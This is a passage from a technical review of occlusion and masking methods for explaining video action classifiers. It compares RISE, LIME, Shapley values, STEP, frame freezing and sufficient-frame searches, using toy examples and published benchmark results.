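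RISE's offset is also visible. The background in the goldfinch map has a higher value than a cue that is necessary for the violin classification, so comparing RISE values between clips makes little sense.

But the Shapley value is 0.45 for each cue in both the goldfinch and the averaging classifier, so these maps alone don't show that one classifier has a spare cue and the other uses both. Occlusion sensitivity distinguishes them, because hiding one cue lowers the goldfinch classifier's score by 0 and the averaging classifier's by 0.45. For two cues, the Shapley value is the mean of what a cue adds to the score when shown alone and what the score loses when only that cue is hidden. Reporting those two numbers separately would give more information than reporting their mean.

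Random masks also have trouble when there is a lot of redundancy. Suppose a diver appears in ten cells of the grid and any one of them is enough for a score of 0.9. A random mask that hides half the cells hides all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so a run of 1,000 masks may contain no such mask at all. The diver's cells would exceed the background by only 0.0009 on average, and the RISE map would be practically blank. In general, with k redundant cells and a probability p of keeping a cell, the advantage over the background is

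0.9 · (1 − p)^k

Keeping only a tenth of the cells would raise the advantage to 0.31, but the network would be run on clips that are 90 percent hidden. The exact Shapley value gives each of the ten cells 0.09, but its average also includes many nearly empty clips. No summary can detect redundancy unless at least some of the runs hide all the copies.

### What the comparisons on video found

In the first version of their study, Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared six methods on TimeSformer, TANet and TPN. They chose 30 clips that all three networks classified correctly from each of two datasets, Kinetics-400 and ETRI-Activity3D, and made 1,080 maps. RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP hid several regions at once. The cuboid version of occlusion sensitivity and a method adapted from LOCO (leave one covariate out) hid one region at a time. The sixth method, univariate predictors, hid everything except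 one region.

The minimal-mask test removes regions in the order of the map and counts the pixels removed before the network's confidence falls by a given amount. The reverse test restores regions to a black video until the confidence rises. Fewer pixels is better in both tests. LIME came first in the removal test, closely followed by RISE and Kernel SHAP. LOCO came fourth, cuboid occlusion fifth and univariate predictors last in both directions. LIME, RISE and Kernel SHAP also had the best deletion and insertion AUC.

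The fairest test of hiding several regions together is to compare LIME, which does this, with LOCO, which hides one region at a time. Both divided the clip into about 200 superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and both filled the hidden ones with black. LIME used 1,000 runs and LOCO about 200, but repeating LOCO's runs would not have changed its map, because it hides each superpixel exactly once with a fixed fill. LIME's lead is therefore good evidence for joint masking. The gap between LIME and cuboid occlusion is harder to interpret because their regions also differed in shape. Cuboid occlusion did worse than LOCO despite using 1,183 runs, which suggests that shape matters too.

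However, the test favours joint masking. It removes one region after another until nothing is left, so most of its steps use clips with many regions hidden. This gives a map based on such clips an advantage over one based on nearly complete clips, even if the user only wants to know what the network relies on in the complete clip.

The study also used black both to make the maps and to test them. If a region looks important because a black patch there confuses the network, blacking it out in the test will confuse the network again. Covert and colleagues used 100 handwritten digits to measure how much such a match between map and test can matter. They deleted the highest-ranked pixels first and recorded the average classification error, so a higher number is better in this version of the deletion test.

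| How the map removed pixels | Summary | Test fills with zeros | Test uses the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | One pixel at a time | 4.80 | 0.40 |
| Zeros | Average while visible, as in RISE | 9.51 | 0.33 |
| Zeros | Shapley value | 10.29 | 0.47 |
| Surrogate | Shapley value | 4.44 | 3.15 |

When the map and the test both used zeros, the two joint methods scored about twice as high as single removal. When the test used the surrogate instead, the Shapley value lost nearly all of its advantage, and the RISE-style summary did slightly worse than single removal. The images were simple and the regions were single pixels, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to video. Still, they are a reason to doubt any ranking based on only one fill.

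Gaya-Morey and colleagues' later study, which also included the comparison of cuboids and tubes, covered ten methods and 2,700 maps. They hid regions with blur instead of black, again both when making the maps and when testing them. LIME remained the best on deletion and insertion, with deletion values up to 31 percent lower and insertion values up to 30 percent higher than other methods, depending on the method and network. Its lead with both fills is reassuring, although each test still used the same fill as its maps. RISE had the best average drop. Cuboid occlusion was weak on these measures but had the highest average hit rate in the pointing game.

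The first version also included a test with three experts. They saw each video with its map, without knowing which method had made it, and answered the question "Do the highlighted regions used in the classification seem reasonable?" on a scale from −2 to 2. RISE averaged 1.56. LIME was about a point lower, followed closely by Kernel SHAP and cuboid occlusion. LOCO scored near zero, and univariate predictors scored −0.68.

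These ratings measure plausibility, since the experts could not know what the networks had used. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that the experts preferred RISE's smooth maps. The smoothness comes from how RISE draws its masks, so a high rating may have little to do with the network. LIME, whose regions have harder edges, matched or beat RISE in the automatic tests.

Univariate predictors, which keep only one region visible, did poorly. In theory they should reveal every cue that is sufficient alone, because keeping only one region eliminates redundancy completely. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that the method failed because the networks had never seen anything like an almost entirely black video. They offer a similar explanation for why Kernel SHAP, which often hides more than half the regions, did worse than LIME.

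### Searching for the best mask

Random masks spend most of their runs on combinations that turn out not to matter. An alternative is to search for a small part of the clip that keeps the class score high when everything else is blurred. An early version of this idea, meaningful perturbation, looks for the mask m that minimises

λ‖m‖₁ − f(m·x + (1−m)·v)

‖m‖₁ is the total area that the mask keeps, v is a blurred copy of the picture, and λ sets how strongly the area is penalized. A good value of λ is hard to find, because the mask keeps nearly everything if λ is too low and almost nothing if it is too high.

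Extremal perturbation, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced for images in 2019, fixes the share a of the picture that the mask may keep, instead of penalizing the mask's size. It then finds the mask of this size with the highest class score. It repeats the search for different values of a and selects the smallest one for which the score reaches a chosen threshold.

To hold the mask to its budget, the method sorts all the mask's values from high to low and compares them with a template r_a that consists of ones for the first share a and zeros for the rest. The search then minimises

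λ‖sort(m) − r_a‖² − f(m·x + (1−m)·v)

For example, suppose a mask has ten values and a budget of 0.2, so the template is two ones and eight zeros. A mask with the sorted values 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and seven zeros gets a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14, multiplied by λ. The penalty pushes the two largest values toward 1 and the third toward 0, but it doesn't depend on where in the picture they are.

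The search starts from an initial mask and improves it by gradient descent, so it needs the gradient of the class score. Someone who can only submit clips and read scores therefore cannot run it. Li and colleagues describe such methods as suitable for black boxes in the sense that they work with any network structure.

### STEP: one budget for space and time

Li and colleagues extended extremal perturbation to video with EP-3D, which sets a single limit on the fraction of pixels left visible across the whole clip. With a limit of 0.1, a clip of 16×112×112 pixels has about 20,000 pixels visible. These can form a square 35 pixels wide in every frame or fill about a frame and a half, so the map can indicate a moment as well as a place.

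A mask with this much freedom can produce a misleading map. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which look meaningless or harmless to people but cause a confident wrong answer. Researchers find these inputs by adjusting an input to raise a class score, and the mask search does almost the same thing. An unconstrained mask could combine scattered pixels from many frames into a pattern that happens to score highly for "diving". The map would then show how to fool the network rather than which parts of the original clip it had used.

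Extremal perturbation reduces this risk within each frame by optimising a small mask and enlarging it smoothly. Li and colleagues' small masks are a seventh of the frame's width and height, so a frame of 112 by 112 pixels has a mask of 16 by 16 values. This method doesn't limit how the mask changes from frame to frame. Penalising differences between successive masks would limit those changes, but it tends to make all the masks alike, which removes the information about time.

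Their solution, STEP (Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbation), adds a term that gathers the visible pixels into compact blobs. It slides an ellipsoid K, 11 pixels wide, 11 high and 7 frames long, through the mask M and computes the average mask value inside it at each position. It then sorts these averages and compares them with a template, as the budget term does:

L_K(M) = ‖sort(M ∗ K) − r_v′‖²

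The asterisk stands for the sliding average, and v′ is the share of ellipsoids that the budget should fill completely. The term is small if most ellipsoids are either entirely visible or entirely hidden. Scattered pixels leave many ellipsoids partly filled, which makes the term larger. The ellipsoids can be in different places at different times, so the mask can still change during the clip.

The size of the ellipsoid partly determines how long an event appears to last in a STEP map. Seven frames are almost half of a 16-frame clip, so if the decisive event lasts two frames, the term pushes the mask to include frames around it.

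### How STEP performed

Li and colleagues tested the method on two networks, the 18-layer R(2+1)D and VGG16-LSTM. VGG16-LSTM processes each frame with an image network, then passes the results in order to a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of earlier frames. Both networks received 16 frames spread evenly over each video. They ran the search with four budgets per network, between 0.02 and 0.2 for R(2+1)D and between 0.05 and 0.3 for VGG16-LSTM.

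The spatial pointing game used 120 videos from the 24 classes of UCF101 that have boxes around the people performing the action. It also used 100 clips from EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of first-person kitchen videos, with boxes around the object the class is named after. A temporal version used 100 clips, five from each of 20 classes. Each consisted of part of an action clip joined to the background footage next to it, and a hit meant that the frame with the highest value belonged to the action.

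The table gives the percentage of hits. EB-R is a method for recurrent networks that traces the output back through the layers. In the two rows with simple smoothing, a weighted average over the two or three frames on each side replaces STEP's extra term.

| Method | People, R(2+1)D | People, VGG16-LSTM | Objects, R(2+1)D | Objects, VGG16-LSTM | Time, R(2+1)D | Time, VGG16-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
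| Grad-CAM | 47.5 | 35.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 | – | – |
| EB-R | – | 46.5 | – | 6.9 | – | 57 |
| EP-3D | 47.6 | 47.2 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 34 | 31 |
| EP-3D, simple smoothing (2 frames) | 47.9 | 52.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 46 | 47 |
| EP-3D, simple smoothing (3 frames) | 50.3 | 54.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 41 | 45 |
| STEP | 56.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 47 | 49 |

STEP improved on EP-3D in every column, so some form of smoothing over time helps on this measure. The evidence for the ellipsoid in particular is weaker. With R(2+1)D, it led simple smoothing by 6.4 points or more for people, but simple smoothing was ahead with VGG16-LSTM. In the temporal test with R(2+1)D, STEP and the better of the two settings differ by one clip in a hundred. EB-R works only on recurrent networks, where it did better than all of them.

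Other numbers are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues do not report what share of each joined clip was action, so we can't tell how often a random guess would have scored a hit in the temporal test. If half the frames were action, guessing would score 50 percent and STEP would be no better than chance. The object scores are very low, at about 9 percent. The maps may be wrong, or the networks may have recognised "cupboard" from something other than the cupboard, and the pointing game can't distinguish these possibilities.

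The same doubt applies to a pattern that Li and colleagues noticed in EP-3D's maps. Without smoothing over time, the masks tended to keep the first and last frames for R(2+1)D and the early frames for VGG16-LSTM. Li and colleagues treat this as a fault, and smoothing did produce more hits. But the networks may in fact respond more strongly to frames in these positions, in which case smoothing would have made the maps more plausible but less faithful.

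They also used the search to compare how much of a clip must stay visible for each network to keep its original probability, which a single-patch scan can't measure. On the UCF101 videos, an average of 17 percent was enough for R(2+1)D, and 28 percent for VGG16-LSTM.

### What joint masking costs

Searching for a mask can also miss redundancy, though differently from single occlusion. If the budget has room for only one of the goldfinch classifier's cues, the search keeps either the head or the wing, and which one may depend on the starting point. If the budget allows both, the second cue adds nothing to the score, so keeping it scores no better than keeping a piece of sky. Covert and colleagues warn that selection methods are liable to pick only one member of a correlated group. For the violin classifier, a mask too small to hold both the violin and the bow scores zero wherever it is. Trying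 several budgets would reveal this, because the score jumps as soon as both cues fit.

Optimisation is slow, too. STEP was the slowest method in Uchiyama and colleagues' timings, and RISE took more than twice as long as any other method in Gaya-Morey and colleagues' first study. Much of RISE's time went into creating and applying the soft-edged masks, so more efficient code could reduce it.

Random masks also add noise to the map. In the goldfinch example with 1,000 masks, two background cells that have no effect would typically differ by about 0.02, and the brightest and darkest of 194 such cells would differ by about 0.07. The two cues would still be clear because they stand 0.225 above the background, but a weaker cue could disappear in the noise. Four times as many masks would halve the noise. Running the method twice with different random masks is a simple way to check which peaks are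 stable.

The most serious drawback of hiding several regions at once is that the result depends more on the fill. RISE and LIME usually hide about half of the clip. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the same share of their convolutional network's input, its predictions shifted to unrelated classes.

A compromise is to hide regions one at a time first, then hide selected regions together. For the 20 most interesting regions, chosen from an occlusion map and a RISE or LIME map, testing every pair takes 190 extra runs. If the drop for a pair is larger than the sum of the two separate drops, the regions are at least partly redundant, as in the goldfinch classifier. If it is smaller, the network uses them in combination, as in the violin classifier. Testing pairs will not reveal evidence that is present in ten places, so it also helps to hide all the regions that show the same object, in every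 frame where it appears.

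## Can occlusion find the moments that matter?

A mask that hides whole frames can show when the evidence for a class appears. Testing each frame in turn takes little compute, since a 16-frame clip needs only 16 tests. But hiding a single frame often barely changes the class score, because the neighbouring frames are nearly identical and contain the same evidence. Most video networks also accept only a fixed number of frames, so the user can't delete a frame without replacing it.

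### An event that no single frame reveals

Suppose all the evidence for "Diving" lies in frames 7 to 10, as the diver enters the water. The probability depends on how many of these four frames remain visible:

| Event frames visible | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Diving" | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Hiding any one of the four frames lowers the probability by 0.01, and hiding any other frame does nothing. The 16 score drops add up to 0.04, although the event is worth 0.80. If the fill itself shifts the score by 0.02, the event disappears in the noise. Longer masks that move one frame at a time give a different picture:

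| Frames hidden at once | Positions of the mask | Largest drop | Positions with that drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.80 | 5 |

The drop stays small until the mask covers the whole event.

*JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) analysed 64 real video clips of 16 frames each and found that 42.5 percent of the visual detail, measured as energy, did not change over time. Most of the moving content could also be recovered from the same place in a neighbouring time step. This redundancy lets networks trained to fill in hidden parts of a video recover them from other frames. *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026) therefore hides the same patches in every frame, which worked 1 percent better than hiding patches at random.

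In *What Places an Action Boundary?*, Lan, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how replacing parts of the input changes the class score in detectors that find actions in long videos. The input is a sequence of steps, each a feature vector computed from a short snippet. Replacing a block of two, four or eight neighbouring steps typically changed the score by 1.06 to 1.76 times the sum of the changes from replacing each step alone. In the diving example, the ratio is 20. On sports videos, replacing half the steps of a detected action lowered the class score by 0.65 when the steps formed one continuous stretch, by 0.55 when they were chosen at random, and by 0.50 when they were evenly spaced.

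These results are consistent with redundancy between neighbours, though Lan and colleagues note that other nonlinear effects may contribute. The ratios could be quite different for a 3D CNN that receives the frames themselves.

### What to put in place of a frame

Suppose a diver moves 6 pixels per frame, from pixel 24 in frame 4 to pixel 54 in frame 9, and we want to remove frames 5 to 8. The frames we replace them with determine the movement in the network's input.

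| Fill | What frames 5 to 8 show | Effect on the apparent motion |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Nothing | The whole picture goes dark and comes back |
| Dataset average | A uniform colour or a vague blur | The same, usually with a weaker jump in brightness |
| Average of the kept frames | The background with a faint smear | The diver dissolves and reappears |
| Interpolation between pixels | Two transparent divers, at 24 and 54 | One diver fades out as the other fades in |
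| Interpolation that follows motion | The diver at 30, 36, 42 and 48 | None, so the mask has removed nothing |
| Freezing from the past | The diver at 24 | The diver stops, then jumps 30 pixels |
| Freezing from the future | The diver at 54 | The diver jumps 30 pixels, then stops |

Frame freezing replaces a removed frame with a copy of a nearby kept frame, so every picture stays realistic. *Disentangling Where and When* prefers it for this reason, and because shuffling frames creates false trajectories and blending them leaves ghost images. The paper describes freezing as reducing the motion to exactly zero, which is true only within the frozen stretch. At the edge of that stretch, the diver jumps five times as far as they normally move between frames.

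Better interpolation makes the problem worse because it can put the removed frame back in the clip. In *MoCKEFA*, Wijayasingha (2026) gives the example of a hand and a ball, whose positions a good program can work out from the frames before and after the gap. If the network could also fill the gap by itself, the frame would be unimportant to that network, and its score drop should be small. But an outside program's ability to fill the gap isn't evidence that the network could.

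In his study of sufficient frame subsets, Wijayasingha measured how much each fill changes the output. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class probabilities before and after filling, multiplied by 10,000. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change. He used MC3-18, an 18-layer network that mixes 2D and 3D convolutions, for UCF101 and the transformer V-JEPA 2 for Something-Something V2.

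| Fill | UCF101, MC3-18 | Something-Something V2, V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing from the past | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Freezing from the future | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Interpolation between pixels | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Black | 10.6 | 189.7 |
| Average of the kept frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |

Freezing changed the output least on both datasets. On UCF101, black frames changed it about three times as much as freezing did, but interpolation changed it only slightly more. On Something-Something V2, even black frames changed it less than twice as much as freezing did. But a low divergence may mean either that the fill causes little distribution shift or that it leaves most of the evidence in the clip. Putting the original frame back, for example, would score 0 without removing any evidence. On UCF101, where one frame often identifies the action, a copied neighbour probably does preserve much of the evidence,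 so low distribution shift can't fully explain freezing's score of 3.6.

The direction of freezing seems to matter little on average. Copying from the past did slightly better than copying from the future on Something-Something V2 in this comparison, but slightly worse in the MoCKEFA experiments, which measured changes in the network's internal features. The direction can matter more for a single clip, because one copy may show the diver in the air and the other the splash. Running both shows whether the result depends on the direction, but takes twice as many passes.

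### Giving every frame a share of the credit

*Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) shortens the clip instead of filling in the removed frames. Price and Damen argue that the choice of substitute strongly affects the result, and that duplicated frames can cause uncharacteristic outputs. They score each frame by its Shapley value, the average change in the class score when that frame is added to a random selection of the others. In the diving example, each of the four event frames gets 0.20 and every other frame gets zero.

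This requires a network that accepts any number of frames. Price and Damen build one from eight small networks, f_1 to f_8, each of which takes a fixed number of frames. They work on features that an image network has already extracted from each frame. For a set X of n frames, the combined score is

f_ms(X) = (1/N) Σ_s [average of f_s over all selections of s frames from X], for s from 1 to N

where N is n or 8, whichever is smaller. The selected frames keep their order. For an empty clip, the score is the share of the class in the training data.

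An exact calculation for a 49-frame video would take about 10^14 evaluations. Price and Damen reduced this to about 49,000 by sampling the selections of frames, and each evaluation runs only the small networks. On 16-frame videos, they came very close to the exact values with fewer than 19 percent of the selections.

They applied the method to Something-Something V2, mainly with the Temporal Relational Network (TRN), which also combines selections of different lengths. In one video of someone closing a cupboard, the highest values went to the first frame, with the door open, and to the frame where the door had just closed. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted only the first of these.

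On average, four of the eight frames in a video lowered the score of the correct class. When Price and Damen discarded the frames with the lowest values first, they could remove six of the eight without losing accuracy. The ranking used the correct label, however, so this method can't select frames when the label is unknown. *READ* (2026) reports that on COIN, a collection of instructional videos, keeping a moderate number of highly ranked frames and replacing the rest with the clip's average sometimes gave higher accuracy than the full clip.

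In both of his papers, Wijayasingha objects that Play Fair explains the combined network rather than the user's original network. This matters less for TRN, because it already combines small networks for different numbers of frames, and Price and Damen use those same networks for predictions and explanations. It matters more for a 3D CNN trained on 16 frames, which has no version for five frames. The user would have to train a separate network for each additional length, and each might rely on different cues. For 3D CNNs, Price and Damen suggest treating each clip of a long video as one unit, since the final prediction averages the clips' scores. This requires no new networks, but it shows only which clip mattered.

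Redundancy also affects the Shapley value. If the camera had recorded the diver's entry in eight frames instead of four, each frame would have a value of 0.10 instead of 0.20, although the event matters just as much. Price and Damen acknowledge that their method treats similar frames separately.

### Grouping frames before sharing the credit

MoCKEFA, short for Model-Conditioned Keyframe Extraction and Fair Attribution, deals with this by merging frames that the network treats alike. It first tests whether frame 1 or frame 2 changes the output less when used to replace both. That frame becomes the keyframe. The method then tests whether this keyframe or frame 3 is the better replacement for frames 1 to 3, and continues until even the better choice changes the output by more than a threshold. The next frame starts a new group, which the method tests in a fresh copy of the original clip.

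To remove a group of frames, Wijayasingha replaces it with copies of a neighbouring keyframe, so the method can use the original network. The method measures the change in the margin, which is the highest logit minus the average of the next three. Each group then gets one Shapley value. If frames 7 to 10 of the dive form one group, that group gets all the credit for the event, however many frames it contains.

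Grouping frames also makes exact Shapley values practical to compute, because there are fewer combinations to evaluate. Sixteen separate frames have 65,536 combinations. At an intermediate threshold, the method found about 4.5 groups per UCF101 clip, and five groups have only 32 combinations.

But the explanation now concerns a different clip, in which one repeated keyframe replaces the frames in each group. At that threshold, R3D classified this clip the same way as the original for 98 percent of the UCF101 videos. On Something-Something V2, a V-JEPA transformer did so for only 91 percent, with 6.4 groups on average. MoCKEFA changes the video rather than the network, which Play Fair changes. A lower threshold brings the video closer to the original but produces more groups, up to nearly one per frame.

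Wijayasingha tested the values by removing groups in order from most to least important and measuring the area under the normalised probability curve, where a lower area is better.

| Order of removal | UCF101, R3D | Something-Something V2, V-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Occlusion of single frames | 0.681 | 0.439 |
| Shapley values of frames | 0.663 | 0.380 |
| Shapley values of groups | 0.646 | 0.340 |

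Single-frame occlusion barely beat a random order on UCF101, as expected if most of its score drops are close to zero. The grouped values' lead is less convincing because the test removes whole groups from the shortened video, which is also how the grouped values are computed. The test also uses frame values only as group averages, which puts them at a disadvantage.

### Searching for frames that are enough

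Instead of dividing the credit, one can look for a few frames that preserve the decision by themselves. The idea comes from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, who searched for sufficient input subsets in text, images and DNA. In Wijayasingha's video version, a set S of frames is sufficient if

(f(x) − f(x_S)) / f(x) ≤ τ

where f is the probability of the class and x_S is the clip with every frame outside S frozen. He mostly uses τ = 0.1, so a clip with a probability of 0.90 must keep at least 0.81. For 16 frames, the search goes as follows:

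1. Remove each of the 16 frames in turn and run the network. Permanently remove the frame whose absence leaves the highest probability.
2. Do the same with the remaining 15 frames, then 14, and so on until one is left. A removed frame becomes a copy of the closest kept frame before it, or after it if there is none before.
3. Start with the last surviving frame and add the others back in reverse order of removal until the set is sufficient.
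4. Freeze all the frames of this set and repeat the search on the rest. Stop when the remaining frames can no longer preserve the decision.

The first ranking takes 16 + 15 + … + 2 = 135 passes. Step 3 needs no new passes if the program has stored the earlier scores. Removal continues until one frame is left, even after the probability has fallen too low, because Carter and colleagues found that the probability can recover as more of the input disappears. Since each removal is final, the search may miss a smaller sufficient set.

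In the diving example, assuming that removed frames leave no evidence behind, one event frame gives a probability of only 0.75, so the first set contains two, which give 0.86. The other two event frames form a second set. The two sets show that the clip contains the evidence twice, which neither the single-frame drops nor the Shapley values reveal directly. According to Carter and colleagues, the search returns several groups of features separately if any one of them is enough, and returns one large set if the network needs all of them. It would therefore return two sets for the toy goldfinch classifier and one for the violin classifier.

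On UCF101, MC3-18 needed an average of only 1.1 of the 16 frames and was right 84 percent of the time, against 85 percent with the full clips. The high accuracy is expected, because the search keeps only sets of frames that preserve at least 90 percent of the predicted class's probability. The frame count is more informative, because freezing a clip with only one frame kept turns it into a still image, so one still image was enough for most of these videos. But the search picked the best frame, and another might have failed. The result also doesn't show that the network depended on this frame when it had the other 15.

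This reliance on still frames may explain one of the network's errors. MC3-18 recognised only 20 percent of the "handstand walking" videos, and it labelled nearly 30 percent of the misclassified ones "handstand pushup". The sufficient sets for push-ups were mostly single frames with the arms bent to different degrees, and frames of someone walking on their hands can look much the same.

On Something-Something V2, order and timing matter more. V-JEPA 2 labelled a video of someone pretending to put an object into a backpack as "stuffing something into something". The sets that supported this label came mainly from the early frames. A set that supported the correct class included the frame in which the person takes the object back out. Keeping only that set raised the probability of the correct class from 0.09 to 0.91, so the other frames had outweighed it in the full video.

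A video can have several separate sufficient sets. V-JEPA 2 averaged 3.6 per video and TimeSformer 1.9, and V-JEPA 2 was also more accurate (67 versus 48 percent). Wijayasingha suggests that relying on more separate pieces of evidence may make a network more robust. Two networks are too few to establish this, and V-JEPA 2 had more room for separate sets because it received 16 frames per video, while TimeSformer received 8. Some of the sets may also be near copies of one another, which the method can't detect.

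Wijayasingha also used insertion AUC to compare the search's frame order with other rankings. For MC3-18, the search scored 0.764, Grad-CAM 0.737 and a random order 0.657. The search should do well on this metric because it is designed to keep the probability high with as few frames as possible, which is what insertion AUC measures. The comparison shows that the search achieves its aim, but not that the other rankings are less faithful.

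### Seven tests of a detector's use of time

Hiding frames can also show whether a network uses more than one moment. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues developed TemporalLens, a set of seven changes to the input of detectors that locate objects or body parts in video. They compared a 3D convolutional detector with a 2D one that receives all the frames stacked as extra colour channels. One dataset shows kidney transplants in clips of 12 frames, and the other shows dairy cows in clips of 20. The detectors had to find the objects, or the cow's joints, in the last frame. Hidden frames were filled with the dataset's average colour. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP), where 1 is perfect.

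| Change to the clip | Surgery, stacked 2D | Surgery, 3D | Cows, stacked 2D | Cows, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| Hide the first half | 0.798 | 0.845 | 0.337 | 0.540 |
| Hide every second frame | 0.765 | 0.849 | 0.320 | 0.399 |
| Hide the last frame | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.246 | 0.880 |
| Keep only the last frame | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.000 | 0.390 |
| Shuffle all frames | 0.781 | 0.813 | 0.483 | 0.560 |
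| Replace every third frame with the one before | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Coarsen the middle 60 percent eightfold | 0.867 | 0.850 | 0.943 | 0.372 |

They also hid the first 20 or 80 percent of the frames, and shuffled all frames but the last.

With the last frame hidden, the 3D detector could still locate the cow's joints from earlier frames, while the stacked detector mostly failed. The 3D detector was correspondingly more affected when the middle of the clip lost detail. In the surgery videos, the last frame alone was nearly enough for both detectors.

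Two rows are relevant to how frames should be hidden. Replacing every third frame with a copy lowered the 3D detector's score on cows by only 0.01, so the replaced frames added little information beyond their neighbours. But hiding every second frame lowered its score more than hiding the first half, although both hide ten frames. If frames are redundant, hiding every second one should do less harm, since each hidden frame still has visible neighbours, and Lan and colleagues did find that scattered gaps do less harm. The fill probably explains the difference. Alternating real frames with a uniform colour makes the whole clip flicker, whereas Lan and colleagues inserted features from other videos.

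These numbers are averages over a dataset, so they describe the detector overall, not its decision on one clip. Hiding the last frame is also an especially hard test for this detector because the labels refer to that frame. A classifier has no target frame, so hiding its last frame would not be a comparable test.

### How long the mask must be, and how precise the answer

A temporal mask has to be long enough to cover the decisive event together with its near copies. The user doesn't know that length in advance, but earlier experiments give a rough idea. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, searched for the frames whose freezing most reduces the class score. Their mask has a value m_t between 0 and 1 for each frame, where 1 replaces the frame completely with the one before:

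x′_t = (1 − m_t) · x_t + m_t · x′_{t−1}

The search minimises the class score of x′ plus two penalties, one for long masks and one for discontinuous ones. Like STEP, it needs the network's gradient. For I3D, a 3D CNN, the masks covered 6.2 of 16 frames on average in eleven classes of Something-Something V2. On KTH, a smaller dataset of actions such as running and clapping, they covered 10.6 of 32 frames.

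These lengths partly reflect the penalties and varied a lot between videos. Mänttäri and colleagues also found that the masks were often too short to lower the score of the other network they tested, which was recurrent. Still, an average of a third of the clip suggests that single-frame masks are usually much too short for a 3D CNN.

For a short clip, one can test stretches of every length. A 16-frame clip has 135 continuous stretches shorter than the whole clip, so hiding each one takes 135 passes, as many as the first ranking in the search for sufficient frames. The shortest stretch that causes a large drop when hidden is then the best estimate of when the event happens. In the diving example, this is exactly frames 7 to 10.

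Averaging the drops over all masks of one length would be less precise. With the 8-frame mask, frames 6 and 11 would get 0.57, while frames 8 and 9, which contain the evidence, would get only 0.54. Moving the mask in coarse steps also loses precision. If the 8-frame mask moves four frames at a time, only its position at frames 5 to 12 covers the whole event, so the result can't locate the event more precisely than that range. The same scan would never completely hide a six-frame event in frames 4 to 9.

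The precision in seconds also depends on how the network samples the video. If it takes consecutive frames at 30 frames per second, a four-frame event lasts 0.13 seconds. If the 16 frames are spread over ten seconds, neighbouring frames are about 0.6 seconds apart. These frames are less alike, so shorter masks may work, but nothing that happens between them reaches the network.

Occlusion shows that a single frame matters only if hiding that frame alone lowers the classifier's score clearly more than hiding other single frames with the same fill. Otherwise, the result applies only to the hidden stretch as a whole. If the action repeats, as in clapping, hiding one clap may not change the score because the next clap is enough for the classifier to recognize the action. The user then has to hide several separate stretches together, or look for separate sets of frames that are each enough for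 the prediction.

Even a precisely identified stretch of video doesn't show when the action starts or ends. In the detectors that Lan and colleagues studied, the steps just inside a predicted boundary contributed only about half to two-thirds as much to the class score as they would have if all steps contributed equally. When the researchers replaced these steps with background from another video, the change in the class score barely predicted how far the boundary moved.

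## Can occlusion tell appearance from motion?

Hiding part of a clip removes both that part's appearance and its motion. Suppose a kitchen robot's classifier labels a clip "put down plate". The network may have recognised the plate and guessed the action from the surroundings, or recognised the downward movement and guessed the object. Covering the plate and the hand lowers the score in either case, so the two occlusion maps can be identical. *Disentangling Where and When*, by Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, uses this example because the two kinds of network fail in different situations. A network that recognises the plate is likely to fail when the hand covers it or a flat lid replaces it, while one that recognises the movement is likely to fail when the person lowers some other object.

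The table shows how two such networks might respond to four versions of the clip, with invented probabilities.

| Version of the clip | Network that uses the plate's look | Network that uses the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Plate and hand hidden in every frame | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One frame repeated 16 times | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Plate swapped for a cup that moves the same way | 0.1 | 0.9 |

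Only the last two versions distinguish the networks, and ordinary occlusion produces neither. Repeating one frame is easy, but it also removes whatever the other 15 frames showed, and the result is unlike anything in the training videos.

### Filtering a finished map

*Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019) raised this problem for 3D CNNs and tried to solve it by making a second map for each frame, using a clip that contained only that frame, and subtracting it from the original map. Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, objected that the network had not been trained on such clips and that the computation grows with the number of frames.

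Hiley and colleagues' own method, selective relevance, needs no extra runs. It measures how quickly each pixel's value in the attribution map changes over time and keeps only the pixels where the change exceeds a threshold. They tested it on 1,010 UCF101 videos with C3D, the 3D CNN that Tran, Bourdev and colleagues introduced. For maps from deep Taylor decomposition, which traces the class score back through the layers, the share of highlighted pixels that were moving rose from 28 to 41 percent. The filter kept little of the original maps, and Hiley and colleagues concluded that motion played a small part in the network's decisions.

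But a changing map doesn't show that the network uses motion. If a network recognises a plate only by its appearance, the highlighted area still moves with the plate, so the map's values change over time and can pass the filter. Checking the result against optical flow doesn't reveal this, because the plate is moving. Distinguishing the two networks in the table requires changing the clip.

### How much accuracy depends on motion

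Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, removed the motion from clips by repeating one frame 16 times. C3D's accuracy on single clips fell from 79 to 54 percent on UCF101 and from 47 to 31 percent on Kinetics. They suspected that much of this loss came from the way they had removed the motion, and built two tools to test this.

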